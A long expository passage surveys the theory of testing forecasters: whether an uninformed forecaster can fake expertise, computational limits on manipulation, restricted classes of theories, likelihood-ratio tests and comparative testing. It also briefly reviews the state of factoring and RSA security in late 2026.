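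Olszewski and Sandroni show that Bob can manipulate any test in which every pass comes at some finite date, even if Alice uses his whole theory. So although a non-manipulable test can reject Bob after finitely many days, it can't always give a successful forecaster a final pass. For some theories and some weather, Alice can only ever report that she hasn't rejected him yet.

### Conditional forecasts

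A whole theory soon becomes too long to write down. For ten yes-or-no events in a row, it contains 1,023 forecasts, and for thirty, more than a billion. Bob could hand over a program that calculates them. If the forecaster is an AI system, Alice could run copies of it on different histories. With a human forecaster, she can ask for a few conditional forecasts before she knows which conditions will hold.

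For example, in January she could ask Bob for the chance of a recession if the central bank raises interest rates in March, and for the chance if it does not. By April she knows which of the two forecasts to score. Bob had to give both forecasts before the decision, so he couldn't adjust his view of the economy to fit it. If his two answers are the same, he is claiming that knowing the decision doesn't help predict a recession, which she may find implausible whatever happens later. She also gets both forecasts in time to act on them.

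She can never check a forecast whose condition did not hold. If she asks a fixed number of such questions and Bob knows how she will judge the answers, he can randomise over complete sets of answers just as he randomises over theories. She can therefore use conditional forecasts to learn what Bob's view implies, but not to prove that he knows the probabilities.

Some honest experts could not take part. Dekel and Feinberg give the example of someone who "feels in their bones" what the next day's weather will be. Such a person may be right every morning and still have no theory to hand over at the start. A meteorologist who relies on each morning's satellite pictures has a similar problem if the histories record only wet and dry days. Alice could include the pictures in the histories, but Bob would then have to give a forecast for every picture that might arrive.

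## When faking expertise takes too much computation

The results so far assume that Bob can do any calculation, however long it takes. The minimax theorem guarantees that a suitable lottery over forecasts exists, but Bob still has to find it in time to give a forecast every morning. If he can't, Alice may be safe even with a test that is manipulable in principle.

### The size of the game

If Alice's test has a deadline and a computer can run it, Bob can always find a lottery by brute force. *Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) describes the search. Bob rounds his forecasts and the odds of his dice to a fine grid, which leaves finitely many strategies, and tries them one by one. For each strategy, he calculates his chance of failing on every possible sequence of weather. He stops when he finds a strategy for which that chance is low enough on every sequence.

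Over 100 days there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need 40,000 years to try out a single strategy.

Bob can save computation by working backwards if the test is prequential. He first finds the best odds for the last day after every possible record of forecasts and outcomes, then for the day before, and so on. With eleven possible forecasts and two kinds of weather, each day multiplies the number of records by 22. Ten days give about 27 trillion records, which a large computer could handle. A hundred days give about 10¹³⁴, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

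Faking calibration takes much less computation, because Bob needs only a few running totals, not the order of events. With 100 possible forecasts, Foster's rule takes at most a few hundred simple steps a day. Hu and Shmaya note that every calibration test can be beaten by a *polynomial-time* strategy, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the record. In their example, Alice checks only whether Bob was on the right side of 50%, and he passes using Foster's rule with two forecasts, 25% and 75%.

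### Weather that defeats every fast forecaster

*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) shows that not every test has such a shortcut. Its first result is that, for any limit on a forecaster's computing time, there is a test that takes somewhat longer than the limit and, with high probability, passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. There is also a sequence of weather on which every forecaster within the limit fails this test once the record is long enough.

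The construction is easiest to follow for a single forecaster who does not randomise. Suppose Bob's program counts the wet days so far and announces (wet days + 1)/(days + 2). Alice can run the program herself before the first day. Each day she writes down the outcome that it considers less likely, or a dry day if it says 50%, and then feeds that outcome back in:

| Day | Bob's chance of rain | Outcome | Probability Bob gave to the record so far |
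| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 | 1/30 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/60 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 | 1/140 |

Alice fails a forecaster only if the weather follows this sequence exactly and the forecasts gave the sequence a probability below ε. With ε = 1%, Bob fails after six days of this weather. Seven days would be enough against any other program, since each day at least halves the probability and 1/2⁷ is below 1%. An informed expert fails only if the sequence occurs despite having a true probability below 1%, so the expert's risk of failing is also below 1%.

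To catch every forecaster whose program runs within the time limit, Alice lists the programs and takes them in the order 1; 1, 2; 1, 2, 3; and so on, one per day. Each day she picks the outcome to which that day's program gives the lower probability. Every program gets infinitely many turns, and after seven turns it has given the whole record a probability below 1%. If a program randomises, she uses the odds with which it picks its forecasts. Her test takes longer to run than Bob's program because it has to run many such programs to work out the sequence.

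Fortnow and Vohra call this result unsurprising. Its main weakness is how long Alice may have to wait. If she lists programs by length, a program of 100 binary digits comes after about 2¹⁰⁰ shorter ones, and its seventh turn comes after about 2¹⁹⁹ days. The weather on which Bob fails is also easy to predict for anyone with slightly more computing time, because they can work out the sequence as Alice does.

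### Weather that spells out prime factors

Their second test uses a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Suppose the outcomes spell a number in binary, followed by its prime factors, the larger first. For 3233 = 61 × 53 this takes 24 days:

110010100001 (3233), 111101 (61), 110101 (53).

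Alice passes Bob if the outcomes do not encode a number and its correct factors. If they do, she multiplies the probabilities he gave to the actual outcomes on the factor days, here the last twelve, and fails him if the product is below ε. The full test also covers numbers with more than two prime factors.

Let ε be 5%. If Bob says 50% on all twelve factor days, the product is 1/4,096 and he fails. He does better if he says 50% only until the first six outcomes have given him 61, then divides 3233 by 61 to get the last six outcomes for certain. His product is then 1/64, or about 1.6%, which is still too low. To pass, he has to know something about the first factor before it appears. He can find it by trial division for a number as small as 3233, but that method would take far too long for a number of several hundred digits.

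An informed expert passes with probability at least 95%. Let P(m) be the true probability that the first outcomes spell the number m, and q(m) the true probability that the correct factors follow if they do. The expert reports these probabilities, and so fails only if q(m) is below ε and the factors appear anyway. The chance of this is

Σ P(m) × q(m), summed over the numbers m with q(m) < ε,

which is less than ε because the P(m) add up to at most 1. For example, if the twelve days after 3233 are really fair coin tosses, the expert says 50% every day and fails only if the coins happen to spell 61 and 53, which has a probability of 1/4,096.

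Now suppose Bob has a program that passes this test with probability at least 95% on every sequence. Anyone could use it to factor a number m:

1. Feed the program the binary digits of m as the first outcomes.
2. Ask for a forecast, draw the next outcome at random with the probability it announces, feed that outcome back, and continue until the outcomes spell a full set of factors.
3. Multiply the factors. If the product is not m, start again.

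If the real weather had spelled out m and its factors, there is at least a 95% chance that Bob's program would have given those factors a probability of at least 5%. Each attempt therefore produces them with probability at least 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. This takes at most about 21 attempts on average, and the chance of failing 100 times in a row is below 1%. So if Bob's program is fast, it can be used to factor numbers quickly.

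### Weather as a conversation with a prover

Fortnow and Vohra's third test is even harder to fake. It uses PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. One such problem is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

An *interactive proof* lets a verifier with little computing power check an answer to such a problem. A prover with unlimited computing power claims that the answer is yes, and the verifier asks it a series of randomly chosen questions. The prover can always convince the verifier if the claim is true, but if the claim is false, the verifier will almost certainly catch the prover in a contradiction, whatever it replies. Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved that every problem in PSPACE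 has an interactive proof.

In the test, the outcomes spell a claim and then the prover's and verifier's messages in turn. Alice fails Bob if all of the following are true:

- The verifier would accept the conversation.
- Bob's forecasts gave each of the verifier's questions a probability of at most 1/√q, where q is the number of possible questions.
- The probabilities he gave to the prover's messages multiply to at most 1/n, where n is the length of the claim.

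An informed expert rarely fails. In each round, a few unlucky questions could let a false claim through, but q is so large that one of them is unlikely to come up even if each has probability 1/√q. If none comes up, at most one series of replies can convince the verifier, and the expert has given that series a probability of at most 1/n.

Bob can pass the test on conversations with a successful prover only if he gives the right replies a probability above 1/n. Someone could then sample replies from his forecasts, as in the factoring argument, and convince the verifier of a true claim after about n attempts. So a fast program that passed this test would give a fast randomised method for solving every problem in PSPACE.

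### Who can pass when the answers are hard

Fortnow and Vohra's 2006 working paper goes too far in concluding that Sandroni's theorem has "little relevance to the testing of practical forecasting algorithms". People do use calibration tests, and Bob can fake calibration with pencil and paper. Alice would also pass him on the factoring test whatever he said, because real weather does not encode numbers and their factors.

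Fortnow and Vohra partly answer this objection with a simple process that draws two large primes at random and announces their product, then the primes. A forecaster who passes the test on this process can factor products of large primes on average. But an honest expert may fail it too. The test passes someone who reports the true probabilities, but an expert who knows exactly how the process works, and not which primes it has drawn, must factor the product to calculate them. With limited computing power, an honest expert can calculate them only by knowing something that Bob does not, such as the primes.

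### Forecasters with unlimited time

Hu and Shmaya drop the time limit and require only that a computer program can carry out the forecaster's strategy. Their test is also computable, uses only the forecasts actually made, and if it rejects, does so at a finite date. For every computable strategy, there is a computable process on which the test rejects that strategy with probability above 1 − ε.

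They again list all programs and prepare a defeating sequence for each. The sequence for program m, counting from zero, is long enough to keep an informed expert's risk of failing on it below ε/2^(m+1). These risks add up to at most ε.

Some programs on the list run forever without producing a forecast. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether another program will stop (the halting problem). Alice gets around this by giving the programs more running time as the days pass. When one finally yields its defeating sequence, she compares it with the early part of the record and, if Bob failed during that period, rejects him belatedly. By putting off work this way, she can even make her test run in polynomial time.

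This protection works only if the test has no deadline, because Bob can find a lottery by brute force for any fixed number of days. Without a deadline, his first forecast must leave him able to avoid failing on any later date, and he cannot check infinitely many dates. Hu and Shmaya show that he could pass any computable test if he had an *oracle*, an imaginary black box that determines whether any given program stops. With it, his chance of passing would be at least 1 − ε − δ for any δ above zero, as in Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem.

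The honest expert has an advantage in this comparison, because Bob's strategy must be computable and the expert's probabilities need not be. But Hu and Shmaya prove that both results still hold if Alice promises a pass only to experts on computable processes.

### When the weather itself is easy to compute

In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) use two terms from the study of interactive proofs. A test is *complete* if a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with high probability, and *sound* if an uninformed forecaster has only a small probability of passing. Their incompleteness theorem shows that limits on computation offer much less protection against uninformed forecasters when Nature is itself a polynomial-time algorithm. In that case, for every complete polynomial-time test, some uninformed polynomial-time forecaster passes with high probability.

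A method called multiplicative weights, which Chung and colleagues list among their paper's keywords, shows how a fast forecaster can exploit easy weather. Suppose Bob has a list of N processes, one of which produces the weather, and can quickly calculate the chance of rain under each. Before the first day he rehearses:

1. He gives all N processes equal weight.
2. He works out the theory that would be true if Nature drew a process at random with these weights. A complete test passes this theory with probability at least 1 − ε if Nature really does so.
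3. He simulates each process to see how often the theory would fail, and raises the weight of the processes on which it fails most.
4. He repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, then picks one of the resulting theories at random and uses it for the real forecasts.

After (ln N)/(2δ²) rounds, his chance of failing is at most ε + δ under each of the N processes on the list, apart from small errors in the simulations. For 1,000 processes and δ = 1%, he needs about 35,000 rounds. Doubling the list adds only about 3,500 rounds, although each round takes longer.

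Fortnow and Vohra's first result concerns forecasters within one fixed time limit, so it does not contradict the incompleteness theorem. If that limit is polynomial, Bob can work out the defeating sequence himself when he has a larger polynomial limit. By contrast, the process with the random primes runs quickly, but the primes stay hidden until it outputs them, so Bob would have to factor to carry out step 2. Alice therefore needs weather whose probabilities are hard to calculate from the record, though the process that produces the weather can be simple.

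### Factoring in December 2026

The defeating sequence and Hu and Shmaya's test need no unproven assumption, but the factoring test assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the same assumption, so attempts to break RSA show how safe the test is.

The best published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. In September 2026, a team at the company Cognition used it to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, with about $400,000 of computing. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), AI sped up the programming but left the method unchanged, and numbers of 2,048 binary digits, the size used in RSA-2048, remain about 10¹¹ times beyond the reach of ordinary computers. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit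 RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November AI agents found a cheaper way to factor older keys of 1,024 binary digits, while keys of 2,048 binary digits stayed secure.

The evidence did not support that autumn's rumours that AI had broken RSA. Some of the rumours probably came from a set of Google Research papers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) cites Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, who pointed out that these papers proved the running time of the number field sieve without unproven assumptions but did not make the sieve faster. At the end of November, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found that no AI lab had published a factoring algorithm.

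In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithm and are not publishing their methods, so readers cannot tell from the statement whether factoring has become easier. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the findings did not break RSA-2048. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could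 with enough computing power.

With numbers of 2,048 binary digits, the factoring test should therefore still stop a forecaster who has only an ordinary computer and published methods. The test would take 4,096 outcomes, or about eleven years at one a day. Alice can't be as confident that it would stop a forecaster with access to an AI lab's unpublished work. It wouldn't stop one with a large quantum computer, since Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* explains that such machines will probably be able to break RSA.

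Alice could replace factoring with another problem whose answer is unique and easy to check, but newer assumptions can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model in July 2026 to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The PSPACE test is safer because a fast method for every problem in PSPACE would also factor numbers, while nobody knows how to solve all of PSPACE quickly with a fast factoring method or a quantum computer.

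## Restricting which theories a forecaster may propose

Alice can refuse some theories before she sees any data. Suppose she permits only theories that, after every history, give rain a chance of at most 20% or at least 80%. Each forecast then gives one outcome a chance of at least 80%, and she passes the forecaster if the likelier outcome occurs on at least 70 of 100 days.

An informed expert with a permitted theory has at least an 80% chance of being right each day, whatever has happened before. Even if that chance is always exactly 80%, the expert has a 99.4% chance of being right on at least 70 days.

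If every day's weather were a fair coin toss, Bob would have a 50% chance of being right each day whatever he forecast. His chance of passing would then be the chance of at least 70 heads in 100 tosses, which is 0.00004. Since coin tossing makes all sequences equally likely, this is also his average chance over all sequences, so on at least one sequence his chance is no higher. A process that is certain to produce that sequence gives rain a chance of 0 or 1 every day, which Alice permits. So however Bob randomises, he almost certainly fails under some permitted process. The best he can do is choose between 20% and 80% by tossing a coin each day, which gives him the same 1 in 25,000 chance of passing on every sequence.

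Shorter records separate the two less well, even with the same pass mark of 70%:

| Days | Correct days required | Expert passes (at least) | Bob's best guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 87.9% | 17.2% |
| 20 | 14 | 91.3% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 35 | 96.9% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 70 | 99.4% | 0.004% |

This test has a fixed deadline and uses only the forecasts that Bob makes. If Alice had to be fair to every possible expert, Bob could manipulate any such test. But the restriction also means that an expert who knows the chance of rain is 50%, and says so, fails before the first day.

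### Why the minimax argument breaks

In the minimax proof, Bob responds to a known lottery over theories by announcing the theory that gives the true probabilities of the weather it produces. Suppose Alice permits the theory that every day has an 80% chance of rain and the theory that every day has a 20% chance, but forbids any theory that gives the first day a 50% chance. If Nature chooses between the two permitted theories with one toss of a fair coin, the first day has a 50% chance of rain, so Bob can't announce the true theory. Because mixtures of permitted theories need not be permitted, he may have no good reply even to a lottery he knows.

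The permitted class also has to be rich enough for a test to screen out ignorant forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni give the example of a class with only two theories, which are very different from each other. Bob can pick one at random and be right half the time, so no test can reduce his guaranteed chance of passing far below one half.

They also show that Alice can exclude much less than in the 70-of-100 example. She permits a theory if, on every history possible under it, the average squared distance between its forecasts and 0.5 over the first m days exceeds some small number δ. With δ = 0.05, a theory's forecasts may be 50% on half the days if they are 10% or 90% on the rest, because the average is then 0.08. Alice passes a permitted theory if the record was at least K times as probable under it as under a fair coin. For any K, the test is fair to permitted experts and non-manipulable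 if the record is long enough. The class of permitted theories is also large in the topological sense, because given enough days, she can bring any excluded theory into it by changing only its forecasts for the distant future.

The restriction still excludes some valuable forecasts. Stewart (2009) points out in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* that a forecast near 50% can be very informative to someone who expected something else. If everyone believes a flood has a 2% chance and an expert knows the chance is 50%, Alice would want to hear from the expert.

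### Restrictions that do not help

Suppose Alice instead requires every forecast to lie between 30% and 70%. If Nature draws a theory from this class by lottery, the chance of rain after any history is a weighted average of the chances under the permitted theories, so it also lies between 30% and 70%. Bob can therefore announce the mixture. The class is *convex*, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members, and *compact*, which here means that it also contains all limits of its members.

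Olszewski and Sandroni prove that their result on delaying rejection also holds for any permitted class that is convex and compact, so Bob can still be nearly sure of surviving a fair test up to a date of his choice. The guarantee now covers every permitted process rather than every sequence. He may fail on some sequences, such as a hundred wet days in a row, but no permitted process makes those sequences likely.

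A more important example is the class of *exchangeable* theories, in which the probability of a record depends on how many days were wet but not on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that every such theory describes a coin with a fixed but unknown chance q of landing on "rain", where q is drawn from some prior distribution. Statisticians often assume exchangeability. Alice learns a lot about the weather from this assumption, but the class is convex and compact, so Bob can manipulate every finite test that is fair to it.

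With an infinite record she can do better. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, construct a test that passes every informed expert on an exchangeable process with probability one and that Bob can't manipulate. It works as follows:

1. Alice finds q from the long-run frequency of rain.
2. She works out Bob's prior for q from his daily forecasts. If he says 1/2 on the first day and 2/3 after a wet first day, then his prior gives q an average of 1/2 and q² an average of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Each further forecast reveals the average of the next power of q, and together these averages determine the prior.
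3. She now has a claimed distribution and a single number supposedly drawn from it. She applies a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's global category test to the pair.

The second step lets Alice recover Bob's whole theory from the forecasts he makes along a single record. She can't do this if she permits every theory, and Shmaya had already proved that Bob can then manipulate every Borel prequential test, even on an infinite record. So Alice needs both the restriction and the infinite data.

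She could estimate q to many decimal places from a very long finite record, but no finite record can distinguish q from its neighbours, and the category test can reject Bob because q is one of the exact values that his prior ruled out. The test is therefore only of theoretical interest. Bob also fails on "most" exchangeable processes only in the topological sense of "most". Sandroni and Shmaya acknowledge this weakness and see their main contribution as showing that a non-manipulable test exists.

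### Naming a date

*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) restricts the forecaster to theories with an unknown parameter that he can learn from the data and then use to predict. He must announce a day T by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp, testable prediction about future frequencies.

Suppose an expert knows that the daily chance of rain is constant and equally likely to be 30% or 70%. On the first day she can only say 50%. After 50 days she can tell which it is with less than a 1% chance of error, so she names day 50 and then predicts a frequency near 30% or 70%. Naming a date gives her time to learn but prevents her from staying vague forever.

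Al-Najjar and colleagues show that an expert who knows the process passes the test and that Bob can't manipulate it. Bob has to choose T without knowing how long the process takes to settle down, and some permitted processes take longer than he is likely to allow.

The class is not compact. It is convex, so the gap between permitted theories that defeats Bob in the 70-of-100 example does not explain the result here. A theory that matches an excluded theory for n days and predicts fair coin tosses from then on leaves nothing to learn after day n, so Alice permits it. As n grows, this theory converges to the excluded one, so Nature can choose a permitted theory as close as it likes to one that Bob may not announce.

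### When a class is testable

Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, found the exact condition that these examples suggest. He calls a class *testable* if, for every ε > 0, Alice has a test that every permitted expert passes with probability at least 1 − ε, but that Bob, however he randomises, passes with probability at most ε under some permitted process. The test must end after a number of days that Alice can calculate in advance from the theory.

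The condition involves an imaginary outsider who does not know which permitted theory is true but has a prior μ over them. (The prior may also include limits of permitted theories.) Averaging the theories with these weights gives the outsider's own theory, Q. Pomatto measures how far apart two theories are by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

‖P − Q‖ = sup |P(E) − Q(E)|, over all events E.

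A class is testable if and only if, for every ε, some prior makes

‖P − Q‖ ≥ 1 − ε for every permitted theory P.

In the 70-of-100 example, Q is the fair-coin theory. The probability that a permitted theory's favoured outcome occurs on at least 70 days is at least 0.994 under that theory and 0.00004 under Q, so the two theories are almost as far apart as possible.

If such a prior exists, Alice passes Bob when his theory gave the record a higher probability than Q did. On a long enough record, he passes with probability above 1 − ε if his theory is true and below ε if Q is true. So if Q were true, Bob would almost certainly fail whatever theory he announced, even if he chose it at random. Since Q is an average of permitted theories, or of their limits, his chance of passing is also below ε under at least one permitted process.

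The other direction uses the minimax theorem, which implies that any test that works must have a single mixture Q under which all of Bob's lotteries do badly. No permitted theory can be close to Q, because Bob could then announce that theory and usually pass.

### The outsider's test at work

Suppose Alice permits only theories with a constant daily chance of rain, and the outsider considers all chances from 0 to 1 equally likely. Over 100 days, the outsider then assigns each possible number of wet days, from 0 to 100, the same probability of 1/101.

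An expert who announces 30% beats the outsider if the observed number of wet days had a probability above 1/101 under that forecast, which happens with 21 to 39 wet days. If 30% is correct, the expert passes 96% of the time. Under the outsider's theory, the same forecast passes only 19 times in 101, and no constant forecast passes more than 21 times in 101. So for any lottery Bob might use, he passes at most about 21% of the time under some constant chance of rain. Over 10,000 days, this limit falls to about 3%, while an expert who correctly says 30% passes 99.7% of the time.

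If Alice permits all exchangeable theories, this breaks down, because the outsider's theory is itself exchangeable and Bob may announce it.

Pomatto applies the condition to several other classes. The class of *Markov* processes, in which tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on today's weather, is testable. In a *mixing* process, today's weather hardly affects the odds in the distant future. A class of mixing processes is testable if, for every n, it contains n theories that disagree completely about the distant future. Suppose the outsider gives each of these theories a weight of 1/n. Pomatto divides all sequences into n groups according to their behaviour in the distant future, one group for each theory. Every mixing theory gives one group probability 1, while the outsider gives that group only 1/n, so the distance between them is at least 1 − 1/n.

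Economists often use a class that fails the condition. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent describe decision makers who start with a reference theory and consider every theory close to it. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log likelihood ratio in favour of an alternative over the reference theory when the alternative is true. If the divergence is at most 0.1, no permitted theory is more than 0.31 from the reference theory in Pomatto's sense. If the test passes true theories with probability 95%, Bob can announce the reference theory and pass at least 64% of the time, whichever permitted theory is true.

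Making the set of permitted theories non-convex is not enough to screen out ignorant forecasters either. Suppose Alice's only requirement is that the first day's forecast be below 25% or above 75%. For any mixture Q of permitted theories, some permitted theory differs from Q by little more than 25 percentage points on the first day and agrees with it afterwards. So if the test passes true theories with probability 95%, Bob can guarantee himself about a 70% chance of passing. Moshe Babaioff and colleagues showed in 2011 that when Alice can use payments instead of a pass mark, she can separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones exactly when the set of permitted theories is not convex.

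Making the class of permitted theories smaller can also make it easier for Bob to pass. If Alice permits only one theory, Bob can announce that one. Pomatto shows that Alice can instead pick any theory as a benchmark and permit every theory whose distance from it exceeds 1 − ε. She can then limit Bob's guaranteed chance of passing to ε, and no larger testable class contains this one.

### Why likelihood ratios are the best tests

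Pomatto proves that no other kind of test would let Alice catch Bob with fewer days of data than a likelihood-ratio test needs. Suppose she fixes how many days she will wait for each theory and how often a permitted expert must pass. Then some likelihood-ratio test gives Bob the lowest guaranteed chance of passing. It compares his theory with an outsider's theory, using a suitable prior and a separate threshold for each theory. This result holds for every class of theories, whether or not the class is testable.

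The proof builds on the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. According to the lemma, if a tester limits the risk of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, a likelihood-ratio test gives the best chance of rejecting it when a particular alternative is true. Here Bob's theory is the hypothesis and Q is the alternative. Pomatto chooses the prior that is hardest for Bob and applies the lemma to each theory Bob might announce.

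The 70-of-100 test is of this kind for theories that use only the forecasts 20% and 80%. Each correct day multiplies such a theory's likelihood ratio against a fair coin by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each wrong day multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The ratio after 100 days therefore depends only on the number of correct days, and with 70 correct it is about 220.

If the number of days is the same for every theory, the test is also prequential. Alice needs only the probability that Bob gave to the actual record, which is the product of his daily forecasts. So for a fixed number of days, Alice could not make an untestable class of theories testable by asking Bob for his whole theory.

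### A tester with her own prior

Pomatto's outsider is a device for building a test. In Stewart's version the outsider is Alice herself. She has a prior over data-generating processes and updates it every day, which gives her a forecast of her own. Bob knows her prior. She passes him if both of the following hold over an infinite record:

- The likelihood ratio of his forecasts to hers eventually stays above 1 by some margin.
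- The sum of the squared differences between their daily forecasts grows without limit.

Without the second condition, Bob could get ahead and then copy her. If her first forecast is a 50% chance of rain, his is 90%, and it rains, the ratio is 1.8. It stays at 1.8 if he repeats her forecasts from then on.

With the restriction, Bob has to keep disagreeing with Alice, which is a losing strategy if her prior is right. When his forecast differs from hers by d, the expected square root of the factor by which the ratio changes that day is at most √(1 − d²). If d is 0.1 every day, the expected square root of the ratio after 1,000 days is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance that he is ahead is at most 0.7%. Under Alice's prior, Bob passes with probability zero, whatever he does.

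An informed expert fails only if Alice's forecasts approach the true probabilities so fast that the sum of her squared errors stays finite, which rarely happens. For example, if she considers all constant chances of rain equally likely, her squared error after t days is typically about q(1 − q)/t, where q is the true chance. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without bound, so an informed expert passes with probability one, even though Alice eventually learns q.

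Alice's prior may be wrong, but Stewart proves that, whatever prior she uses, the processes on which an informed expert has any chance of failing form a first-category set, which is small in a topological sense. A test that compares the long-run frequency with the expert's first forecast would also work if the chance of rain is constant, but it would fail informed experts on most other processes. The topological guarantee is as weak here as elsewhere, and Alice has to wait forever for a final verdict.

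### Is having no prior the real problem?

Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, argues that the pessimistic results come largely from refusing to use a prior. His example is essentially the one-day test, which an informed expert and Bob both pass half the time in the worst case. But if the chance of rain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expert passes 75% of the time on average, while Bob still passes only 50%. If Alice initially thought the forecaster was equally likely to be informed or uninformed, a failed test should raise her probability that he is uninformed to 2/3.

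Over many days this becomes strong evidence. If each day's chance of rain is an independent draw from the same prior, an expert has a probability above 99% of being right on at least 63 of 100 days, while Bob's probability is 0.6%. This version allows any theory. Alice relies instead on her belief that the chance of rain is often far from 50%, which serves much the same purpose as the restriction in the 70-of-100 example.

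Stewart makes a related criticism of the demand that every true theory must pass. Suppose Alice changes a test so that it always fails one particular theory. She loses something only if she gives positive probability to that exact theory being true. To insist that every theory pass when it is true, she would have to take seriously, for each of uncountably many theories, a prior that gives that theory positive probability. Stewart regards this as an extreme form of aversion to uncertainty.

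The standard reply is that a tester who knows enough to restrict the theories may not need an expert, because she can learn the probabilities from the data herself. Olszewski and Sandroni also give this reply to defend assuming nothing about the process. The same issue arises in Stewart's test, which fails an informed expert precisely when Alice learns quickly on her own. Stewart considers this a small loss, because the expert's forecasts then soon add little to hers.

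The reply is strongest when a few numbers describe the whole process, and much weaker against the 70-of-100 test. Alice may be sure that someone with the right knowledge could predict each day's weather with at least an 80% chance of being right, yet have no idea herself which days will be wet. Past data may never tell her, however much she has, because the more likely outcome can change from day to day in any way. An expert who knows each day's more likely outcome would be useful, and 100 days are enough to test a claim to know it. But if Alice is wrong about how predictable the weather is, she may reject an honest expert, and the test gives her no way to check her assumption beforehand.

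## Testing rival forecasters against each other

Alice needs no assumptions about the weather if she can compare Bob with a second forecaster, Carol, who knows the true probabilities. Bob and Carol hand in their forecasts at the same time each morning. Alice wants to find out which of them is the informed expert.

Suppose a daily coin flip that Bob never sees sets the chance of rain at 90% or 10%. If Alice tests Bob alone, he can announce 50% every day. This is the true theory for someone who can't see the coin, so a test that reliably passes the true theory has to pass him with high probability. Carol sees the coin and announces 90% or 10% accordingly. After ten days, her forecasts will typically have assigned the actual weather about 40 times the probability that Bob's did.

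Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, explain why an informed rival overturns the impossibility result. In the minimax proof, Bob replies to any lottery over processes by announcing the lottery itself as his theory. This no longer suffices when a rival knows which process the lottery picked.

Bob is safe again if he can work out Carol's forecasts in advance. Suppose she uses only a published formula, (wet days + 1)/(days + 2), and after ten days Alice picks whoever gave the record the higher probability. Bob can rule out one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, as in Pomatto's benchmark example, and beat Carol with probability 1,023/1,024, whatever the weather. Foster and Vohra had this case in mind when they warned that a comparison can be just another known test. If Carol is informed, knowing that she reports the truth doesn't help Bob, because he would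 have to know the truth himself to work out her forecasts.

### Following the likelihood ratio

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to the actual outcomes and picks the forecaster with the larger product. Suppose the chance of rain is always 0.7. Carol says so, and Bob says 0.5. A wet day multiplies the likelihood ratio of Carol's theory to Bob's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows each day by

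0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082.

A ratio of 20 has a logarithm of 3.0, which takes about 36 days at this rate. It takes much longer if Bob's forecast is closer to the truth:

| Bob's forecast | Average daily growth of the log ratio | Days to a ratio of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 | 139 |
| 0.69 | 0.00024 | 12,700 |

Luck still matters on short records. If Bob forecasts 0.5, he has a 9% chance of being ahead after 36 days and a 2% chance after 100 days. By Ville's inequality, the chance that he ever leads by a factor of 20 is at most 5%.

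The theorem covers every data-generating process and every strategy Bob might use, provided that one of the two forecasters is informed. For any ε above zero there is a number K, which depends only on ε, such that with probability at least 1 − ε one of the following is true:

- Alice picks the informed expert.
- Bob's forecasts were within ε of the informed expert's on all but K days.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein stress that the test reaches any desired precision in a fixed finite time. It also needs no prior knowledge of the process and no forecasts for histories that never happened.

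They obtain K from Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 1992 theorem about supermartingales, which are random quantities that never rise on average. If Carol is informed, the ratio of Bob's likelihood to hers is a supermartingale. Fudenberg and Levine showed that a positive supermartingale that keeps moving by noticeable amounts will very probably drop close to zero by a date that doesn't depend on the details of the process, and stay there.

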